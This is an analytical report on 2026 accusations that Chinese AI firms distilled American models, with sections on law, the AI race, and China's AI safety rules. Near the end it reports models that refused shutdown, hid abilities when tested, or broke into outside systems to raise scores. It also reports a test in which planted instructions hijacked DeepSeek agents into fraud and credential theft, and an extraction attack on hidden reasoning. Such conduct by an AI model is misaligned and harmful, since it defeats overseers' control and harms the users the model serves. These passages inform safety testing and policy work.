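On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also listed the models they said the companies had used. DeepSeek's list included four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok.

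The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies dated DeepSeek's campaigns to late 2024 and accused Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens by mid-2026. They also criticized DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. They said only that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them.

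Intelligence agencies may have sources that companies lack, such as intercepted messages. But they rarely reveal these sources, so readers of the advisory have to take its findings largely on trust. The agencies also serve a government that wants to preserve the American lead, and its officials had threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions that July.

One of the government's claims is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic has published. The agencies included Claude Fable 5 among 18 American models that they said Moonshot had distilled for Kimi K2 and K3. But Anthropic reported that same month, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos model. It discusses Fable in the Z.AI case, and says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its requests to the older Opus models.

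Moonshot also had little time to use Fable's answers. Fable was still new in June, when Anthropic temporarily withdrew it, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. But MiniMax's quick switch earlier in the year suggests that a developer could have collected some of Fable's answers in time for the last stages of training. The agencies may also have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. The totals are minimums. They cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also shows daily averages. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the averages are based on the assumption that the campaigns lasted for all of May, June and July.

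| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. It said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself.

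Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi, and some had entered passwords or confidential documents. Anthropic says that both companies also saved Claude's reasoning from such exchanges to train their own models.

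Some of Anthropic's evidence could go beyond traffic records. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models. A company that asks Claude to write such software reveals what the software is for. This might explain how Anthropic could say that Alibaba had used the answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, a claim that a count of requests could not support. But Anthropic did not publish the conversations.

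The totals are also hard to interpret, because an exchange might be a one-line reply or a long piece of programming, and the developer might discard the answer. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so each company's total depends on how well Anthropic separated their requests.

### Why did the Alibaba figure grow fivefold?

In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, and in September it attributed 151 million. Much of the difference comes from the periods covered. The June figure covers 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and the September figure covers May to July. The periods overlap by about five weeks, so adding the figures would count many exchanges twice.

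The campaign also seems to have grown. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If those requests arrived evenly, about 23 million of them fell in May and early June. That would leave 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.3 million a day, which fits Anthropic's statement that the campaign peaked at nearly three million a day.

Anthropic may also have discovered later that Alibaba was behind some of the earlier traffic. The company says Alibaba used two main groups of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first. It is harder to explain why Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in June, but in September put the first group at nearly 5,000 and gave no size for the second.

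### What did OpenAI find?

On 30 September OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of users had reached 15,000.

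OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of this activity to Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It gave no technical evidence for the link, citing security. Independent researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. Their work supports OpenAI's account of the method but does not identify who used it.

Anthropic described a similar method in its September report and also attributed it to Moonshot. Agreement between two competing American companies makes a simple mistake less likely, but they exchange information about such campaigns and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

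Most of this campaign took place after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the reasoning it collected would have been more useful for a later model than for K3. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it too early to say whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, although Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation only hours before.

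### Is there evidence from anyone else?

The best evidence that doesn't come from the accusing companies or the US government concerns Z.AI. In November 2026, two people familiar with the matter said that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of them blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). These safeguards could hardly delay a company that wasn't using the outputs of American models. But the source is anonymous, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

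Researchers can also look for traces of copying in a finished model. A model trained on Claude's answers might call itself Claude or repeat phrases Claude often uses. Such traces are weak evidence by themselves, because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text and any developer that collects web pages will pick some up.

The claim that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's is easier to test. Moonshot publishes the weights of its main models, so a customer who had kept the answers could ask the published model the same questions and compare. The customer would need many examples, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the saved answers matched Claude's instead, that would support Anthropic's account without relying on its records.

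Toner told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies, but that public information did not show how much it had helped them. Later accusations are more detailed and involve many more exchanges, but they have not shown outsiders what went into any Chinese company's training data.

### How have China and the companies replied?

China's Commerce Ministry first replied directly to the accusations against Moonshot on 27 July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the American claims had no evidence or legal backing and applied a double standard. The ministry added that Chinese models had appeared very soon after American ones and that some were already among the best in the world.

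A Chinese company is unlikely to have copied an American model that came out only a few days before its own, but it could have copied an older one. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted its Opus models, which were not its newest.

The ministry replied again on 9 September, the day after the advisory. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

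The ministry both rejected the accusations and defended distillation. These positions are compatible if the ministry means that Chinese companies use distillation but do not depend on it. In July it objected to the claim that they were "relying on" distillation, but it did not plainly deny that any of them had trained on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers.

The companies have said very little. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers accused in February had responded by the time it published. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in June, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies named in September had replied. A company that faces possible sanctions has good legal reasons to stay silent whether or not the accusation is true. But their silence leaves Anthropic's most specific claims unanswered, such as the claim that Moonshot's requests matched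 its senior staff.

One part of the double-standard charge is that American companies distil too. In July the ministry said that many of them had trained on the outputs of Chinese models. It named no companies and gave no evidence, which is also what it accused Washington of doing. The comparison is also incomplete, because several Chinese developers publish models under licences that allow American companies to train on the outputs if they follow the terms, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had refused permission to train on theirs.

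The other part concerns the American companies' own training data. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. It is awkward for a company that defends this practice to object when rivals train on its model's answers. American companies can reply that they object to fake accounts and broken contracts as well as to the copying. This reply is strongest against a developer that used fake accounts and weakest against one that merely bought or found the answers.

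### Did it break contracts or laws?

If the accusations are true, much of the conduct broke contracts. Anthropic's terms exclude users in China, and all three leading American companies concluded that the campaigns violated their terms of service because the aim was to train competing models. But those terms may be hard to enforce. A reseller in a third country may have opened the account under a false name, and SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought its records from data vendors, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

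Whether it broke any law depends partly on what the developer took. US law clearly protects internal documents, as the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding showed. A model's ordinary answers are less clearly protected, because the company sells them to the public. Toner suggests that distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The argument is probably stronger for hidden reasoning, which companies take steps to protect. A defendant could reply that US trade-secret law allows people to study a product they have lawfully obtained and work out how it was made. But that defense would be hard to sustain if the developer gained access through stolen passwords or fake accounts.

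Copyright law helps the American companies less. US law generally gives no copyright to text without a human author, so Anthropic can't easily claim Claude's answers as its property. The companies also defend their own training on copyrighted books and articles as fair use. The more broadly courts accept that defence, the harder it is to argue that training on a chatbot's answers is theft.

Fraud is a simpler charge. Anthropic says that resellers opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used stolen login details, which would be a crime whatever they did with Claude's answers. But to hold a Chinese developer responsible, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the developer took part or knew how the reseller got access. Chinese developers may also have broken privacy laws if they sent customers' data to Claude without telling those customers, many of them Chinese, who would then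 have their own complaint against the developers.

Osmonbekov reports that the export controls in force in June 2026 did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government could impose such sanctions without proving in court that distillation was already illegal.

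## What do the copying claims show about the race and about trust?

Distillation has almost certainly helped Chinese developers, but nobody outside those companies can say how much. People draw broad conclusions from it about whether the United States can hold its lead and whether China would keep an agreement, though most of these depend on further assumptions that the evidence does not settle.

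### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

US officials have differed on how important distillation is. The intelligence agencies' advisory of September 2026 called it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In November a US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Yet in its April memorandum the White House had conceded that distilled models do not match the originals' full performance. It objected, Axios reported, that foreign developers could release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

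These statements are compatible, because a company can build its strategy around distillation and still owe most of its progress to something else. The agencies can study a company's strategy through account records and intelligence, but to show that distillation caused most of the progress, they would have to know how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, explains why it is hard to find out how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. They would need the developer's private data, and a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is a poor substitute. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles,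 which may be because those skills are easier to extract, or because Chinese developers used their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS nevertheless thinks distillation matters a great deal. It argues that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but weaker evidence that they would be far behind without it, since a company will also invest in something that saves it a few weeks.

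Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate that it was unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese companies could follow so closely, though she testified in April, before Anthropic published its much larger counts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, also argues that people have oversold distillation's effect. China has many researchers of its own. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a sample of authors from a leading AI conference in 2025, of whom 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States.

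The timing of China's progress casts some doubt on the claim that distillation was the main cause. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, measures the gap with Epoch AI's capability index. American models led by about 26 points in September 2023 but by only about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about nine. The agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, so much of the narrowing probably came before them, and the gap then widened while they continued. However, Chinese developers may have started earlier on a smaller scale, and American companies also made rapid progress in 2025. SCSP recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and warns that the narrowing gap does not prove that distillation caused it.

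### How much could the copied answers teach a model?

Anthropic counted exchanges, but developers measure training data in tokens. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain about 300 billion tokens, and the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek in February would contain 300 million. Developers pretrain leading models on tens of trillions of tokens. In a pretraining set of 30 trillion, the exchanges attributed to Alibaba would make up about 1 percent and those attributed to DeepSeek 0.001 percent.

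The exchanges may have been much longer than that. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is plausible if most of the exchanges were long programming tasks.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
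|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion | 230 to 575 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 121 to 303 billion |
| DeepSeek, as reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |

Even the highest of these figures is only about an eighth of a 30-trillion-token pretraining set. But distilled answers are more useful after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on a small number of high-quality solutions. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that this data contained 6.4 billion tokens, or roughly 8,000 per sample. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Alibaba collected 47 times as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning data contained.

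At 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's February total was only a twentieth the size of R1's fine-tuning set, and at Lambert's rates it was at most three-fifths. Lambert expected those exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but thought that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve theirs meaningfully. He wrote this before DeepSeek's July campaign, in which Anthropic counted 80 times as many exchanges as in DeepSeek's February total.

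A few good examples can matter because training often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever it did when it succeeded. If it never succeeds, it has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a teacher's solutions raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to more than 99 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects the largest benefit when a developer moves into a new field, such as advanced physics.

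After this start, the student model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating these attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. He therefore thinks distillation matters less as this stage takes up more of training. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers who build open models have struggled to distil from the most advanced systems, and a smaller one sometimes works better.

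Token counts can also understate the effect of copying. A one-word grade from an American model adds almost nothing to the count but can steer the student model's training. CNAS notes that developers also use American models to remove errors from their data.

Early research made imitation look superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers rivalled ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had learned its style but had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the data did not cover well.

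DeepSeek reported a much better result in its 2025 R1 paper. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's 800,000 samples, and the model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained with extensive reinforcement learning but no teacher solved only 47 percent. Models can evidently learn more than style from written-out reasoning, at least in mathematics. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning because R1 was its own model, whereas American companies try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

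Better defences may soon provide a test of how much Chinese progress depends on copying. EconoTimes reports that by October 2026 Anthropic's new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If American models' answers were the main source of Chinese progress, and other American companies protected theirs equally well, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Z.AI's trouble with GLM-5.5 fits that prediction, but the short lag of Moonshot's K3.1 Pro does not, although Moonshot could have collected its data before the safeguards took effect.

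### Is China weaker than it looks?

Some people conclude from the copying that the United States could keep its lead by cutting off China's access to American models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that punishing distillers would buy time to develop American models safely. This would work only if Chinese developers depended on a continuing supply of answers from American models and the United States could stop that supply.

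Chinese models may be weaker than they look. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own results, but tuning a model to public tests would produce the same pattern without any distillation. Cutting off access would slow Chinese companies' future progress but would not reverse what they have already achieved, because a model keeps the skills it has learned from Claude after Anthropic closes the account. CNAS points out that other Chinese developers can then distil that model.

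It would also affect some companies more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack good data, whereas those inside large technology groups can use data from the group's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of by far the largest campaign, so having other data evidently does not remove the temptation to distil. Alibaba may still be better able than Moonshot to do without answers from American models.

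Stopping the supply would be difficult. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models to Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, sometimes at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Uren expects this market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban on access. Anthropic's October figures suggest that a company can do better than Uren expects, but Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and distillers had had little time to find ways around them.

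### Does copying make a lead worthless?

Chinese models still lag American ones by two to eight months after almost two years of reported copying campaigns, which suggests that copying is neither fast nor nearly complete. This weakens another argument that a supporter of agreements might make, that racing achieves little if rivals can copy each advance. Even a lead of a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity.

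The argument also depends on the leader letting outsiders use its best models, because a developer has to query a model to distil it. If an American company kept a model for its own research, a rival would have to steal the weights or learn the methods some other way. Copying therefore erodes a commercial lead more than one based on secret military systems or automated research. Lambert thinks companies could restrict their strongest models to their own products, but doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling direct access to its models.

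Investors may spend less on keeping a lead that others can copy. One sponsor of a bill on distillation told CyberScoop that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Copying has not removed the companies' reason to race, since they have so far kept spending heavily.

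### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* warns that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. It refers to research but gives no measurements. The warning is plausible because American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model trained only on Claude's answers to programming questions would have few refusals to imitate.

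Developers can also choose to copy refusals or add their own safety training. Anthropic reported, in findings quoted by Interconnects, that DeepSeek used Claude to produce censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Distillation can therefore add restrictions too, in this case ones that suit Beijing. In its memorandum, the White House complained about losing guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which is a separate concern from whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

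American tests have found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, but they do not show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek might have released equally permissive models without using Claude. Researchers could learn more by training two copies of a model, one on distilled answers and one on other data, and comparing how often each refuses dangerous requests. If distillation turned out to weaken safeguards, the United States would have reason both to prevent it and to help Chinese companies test their models before release.

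### Would a country that tolerates copying keep an agreement?

The copying also leads some people to doubt that China would honour a safety agreement. To draw that conclusion, they have to assume that a company's breach of contract predicts how its government would treat a promise to another state. The agencies alleged only that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate records and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not instruct companies to distil American models.

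Some of the distillers do work for the state. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is closer to government conduct than anything Moonshot did. But the researchers probably do not think they are breaking a promise, since they described the practice in papers and patents. No known agreement between the two governments forbade it.

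US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing evidently cares more about its AI industry than about American companies' terms of service. Most governments would probably have similar priorities, so this is weak evidence about whether China would keep an agreement that served its own interests.

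How much the copying should lower trust in China depends on how likely a government that would comply with an agreement would be to tolerate it. Suppose an American official initially sees a 50 percent chance that China would comply with a certain agreement, and a government that would cheat was certain to tolerate the copying. If a government that would comply had a 90 percent chance of tolerating it, the official's estimate should fall only to 47 percent (0.45/0.95). If that chance was only 50 percent, the estimate should fall to 33 percent.

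An incident channel requires little trust, so neither result would rule one out. A limit on training requires much more, and the official probably had too little trust for that to begin with. The copying therefore matters most for agreements that require a moderate amount of trust, such as common rules on what models should refuse to do.

It also raises the question of whether Beijing would restrain its companies, since any limit on frontier models would depend on that. The government already makes developers register and test their models, so it has the means to restrain them. Just Security suggests that the United States should relax its sanctions in return for verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the fake accounts. American companies could use their own records to help check whether China kept such a promise, though they might not identify every customer behind a reseller.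 If China made the promise and the campaigns continued, that would be much stronger evidence of bad faith than anything the United States has now.

### How has the United States responded?

American companies have begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This helps because a distiller can spread its requests across several services, so that each company sees only some of them. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it will not pass their questions and answers to the companies whose models it hosts. CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes, short codes computed from a request's text. Two companies could then tell that they had received the same request without revealing its text to each other.

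Legal uncertainty has slowed this cooperation, because companies fear breaking antitrust law or a law that restricts disclosing customers' communications. CNAS wants the government to confirm that sharing is lawful. The bipartisan bill that Johnson describes, introduced in October 2026, would have the government develop guidance on countering distillation.

Stronger defences can also inconvenience honest customers, which Toner warned could make American products less competitive. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. For a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 mistakes a day. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and calls for government action as well.

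By mid-November the government had imposed little direct punishment for distillation, and Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass the House committee's sanctions bill. In June the administration was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but Uren reports that it held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The listing might not have stopped the copying, because according to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat online access to a model as an item covered by export rules.

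Just Security proposes raising the pressure in stages. The government would start with the Entity List, then restrict cloud services and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. It would block the companies' property and dealings only if they kept distilling, so a company that stopped could avoid the worst penalties. If the government began with the harshest sanctions, it would have little left to threaten.

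The United States did sanction five Chinese companies on 19 October, but over a different matter. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) links them to a former Google engineer accused of stealing intellectual property. The US government also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That order reduces Chinese companies' sales but does not stop them from copying.

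Restricting access to American models would be more effective, but it would also shut out legitimate users. Uren thinks the June controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. Uren (2026) argues in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that chip controls are the government's most effective tool, and Lambert also expects limiting chip sales to achieve more than trying to block distillation. Even a company with millions of copied answers needs chips to train its own model and serve its customers.

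If Beijing carried out its threat of countermeasures, it could not do much direct harm to American AI companies, because they do little business in China. Just Security predicts that it would restrict exports of critical minerals instead, as it has before. The United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a long interruption in supply could harm industries unrelated to distillation.

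### Did the accusations prevent talks?

Less than three weeks after the agencies published their advisory on 8 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the AI dialogue. Accusations of copying, even from American intelligence agencies, evidently did not make talks impossible. Agreeing may have been easier because the United States had not yet imposed sanctions for distillation, and because talks require little trust.

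Beijing kept the two issues apart again in October. In a single statement, China's Commerce Ministry condemned the ban on Chinese AI products and the trade-secret sanctions, threatened to take "all necessary measures", and urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue. Future sanctions could still unintentionally disrupt contacts between experts, since a company might refuse to let its researchers meet anyone from a blacklisted developer. Just Security therefore recommends a narrow exception to sanctions for discussions of AI safety and risk.

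## Does China want AI safety agreements, and on what terms?

The Chinese government wants to work with the United States to reduce some AI dangers, provided it takes part as an equal and does not have to slow its own companies. It already regulates AI more heavily than the US government does, but its binding rules mostly concern information and consumer protection. Its strongest warnings about catastrophe appear in voluntary guidance.

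### Which dangers do China's rules address?

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. Developers have to register and test their models, and Sheehan writes that experts from industry, universities and government draft the technical standards. Lee (2026) writes in the SCSP newsletter *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that officials first used this system to control information and that politics still weighs most on developers. They have more immediate reason to worry about a model's wrong answer to a politically sensitive question, which can endanger their business now, than about a dangerous ability that might appear in two years.

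Companies also have to label AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fraud but serves the state too. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk and put political security first. He warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Lee notes that Chen's remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, but not slower development.

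China's rules on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, address a different kind of harm. The final version bans virtual partners for children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety.

China's work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, comes closer to addressing the dangers that worry American researchers. TC260, a standards committee supervised by the CAC, has proposed eight new standards for agents and wants six of them within one to two years. Concordia AI says the committee concentrated on everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use. But the committee also proposed limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene.

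Catastrophic risks get the most attention in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement escape human control. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to raise a test score. It also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks.

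Some of these concerns are older. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the 2025 version was meant to protect "the long-term survival of humanity", China Daily reported. But TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

The framework is not law, but Wen Yuheng, a Beijing legal scholar, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. It may also preview technical standards and possibly regulations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the previous version could.

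| Measure | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing | Yes | Political content and control of information |
| Content labels | Yes | Fraud, fakes and control of information |
| Companion chatbot rules | Yes | Harm to users, especially children |
| Agent standards | Mostly still in preparation | Leaks and unauthorised actions, with some attention to loss of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Many risks, including loss of control and automated cyberattacks |

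Beijing could close the gap between its warnings and its laws fairly easily, because a regulator that already tests models for political content could also test whether they help with biological weapons. So far it has moved slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law gave AI developers no new duties. Chinese officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column. The presence or absence of limits on dangerous abilities in that law will be better evidence of Beijing's priorities than another edition of the framework.

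### What do Chinese companies do about safety?

Chinese developers have made safety promises more readily than they have published evidence. Zhipu (Z.AI) was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries, but cautions that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do.

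The record on disclosure is poor. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which developers published a safety report with only 3.6 percent, or about 31. Thorbecke also cites a more favorable finding from Concordia AI's annual survey, that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results in the past year. However, a company needed to report results with only one release to count.

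Some Chinese companies do more safety work than they publish. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks but keeps the results private. Such tests may make the models safer, but they can't reassure American officials who don't see the results.

Chinese AI companies became more open about safety in late 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, which lets a developer stop if the first users find something dangerous. Thorbecke reports these steps as signs that the industry is taking safety more seriously. But they are recent, and no law requires the companies to repeat them for their next models.

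Chinese researchers have also tried to define how much AI risk is acceptable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that should stop a model's development or release. Lee thinks the researchers who work on such risks have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. But their field is growing. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

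Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors models from both countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, in a year, the highest risk score rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks and 50 percent for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while the cyberattack scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summed up the organisation's latest results as better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control.

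### How well do Chinese models' safeguards work?

The most detailed measurements come from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would come across them while working for a user. DeepSeek's R1-0528 obeyed them 12 times as often as leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents harmed the user by sending fraudulent emails, running harmful software and stealing login details. In a separate test, where users themselves made openly malicious requests, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of them.

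CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek had evidently paid attention to what its models said about politics, but it had either put less effort into making them refuse attackers or been less successful at it.

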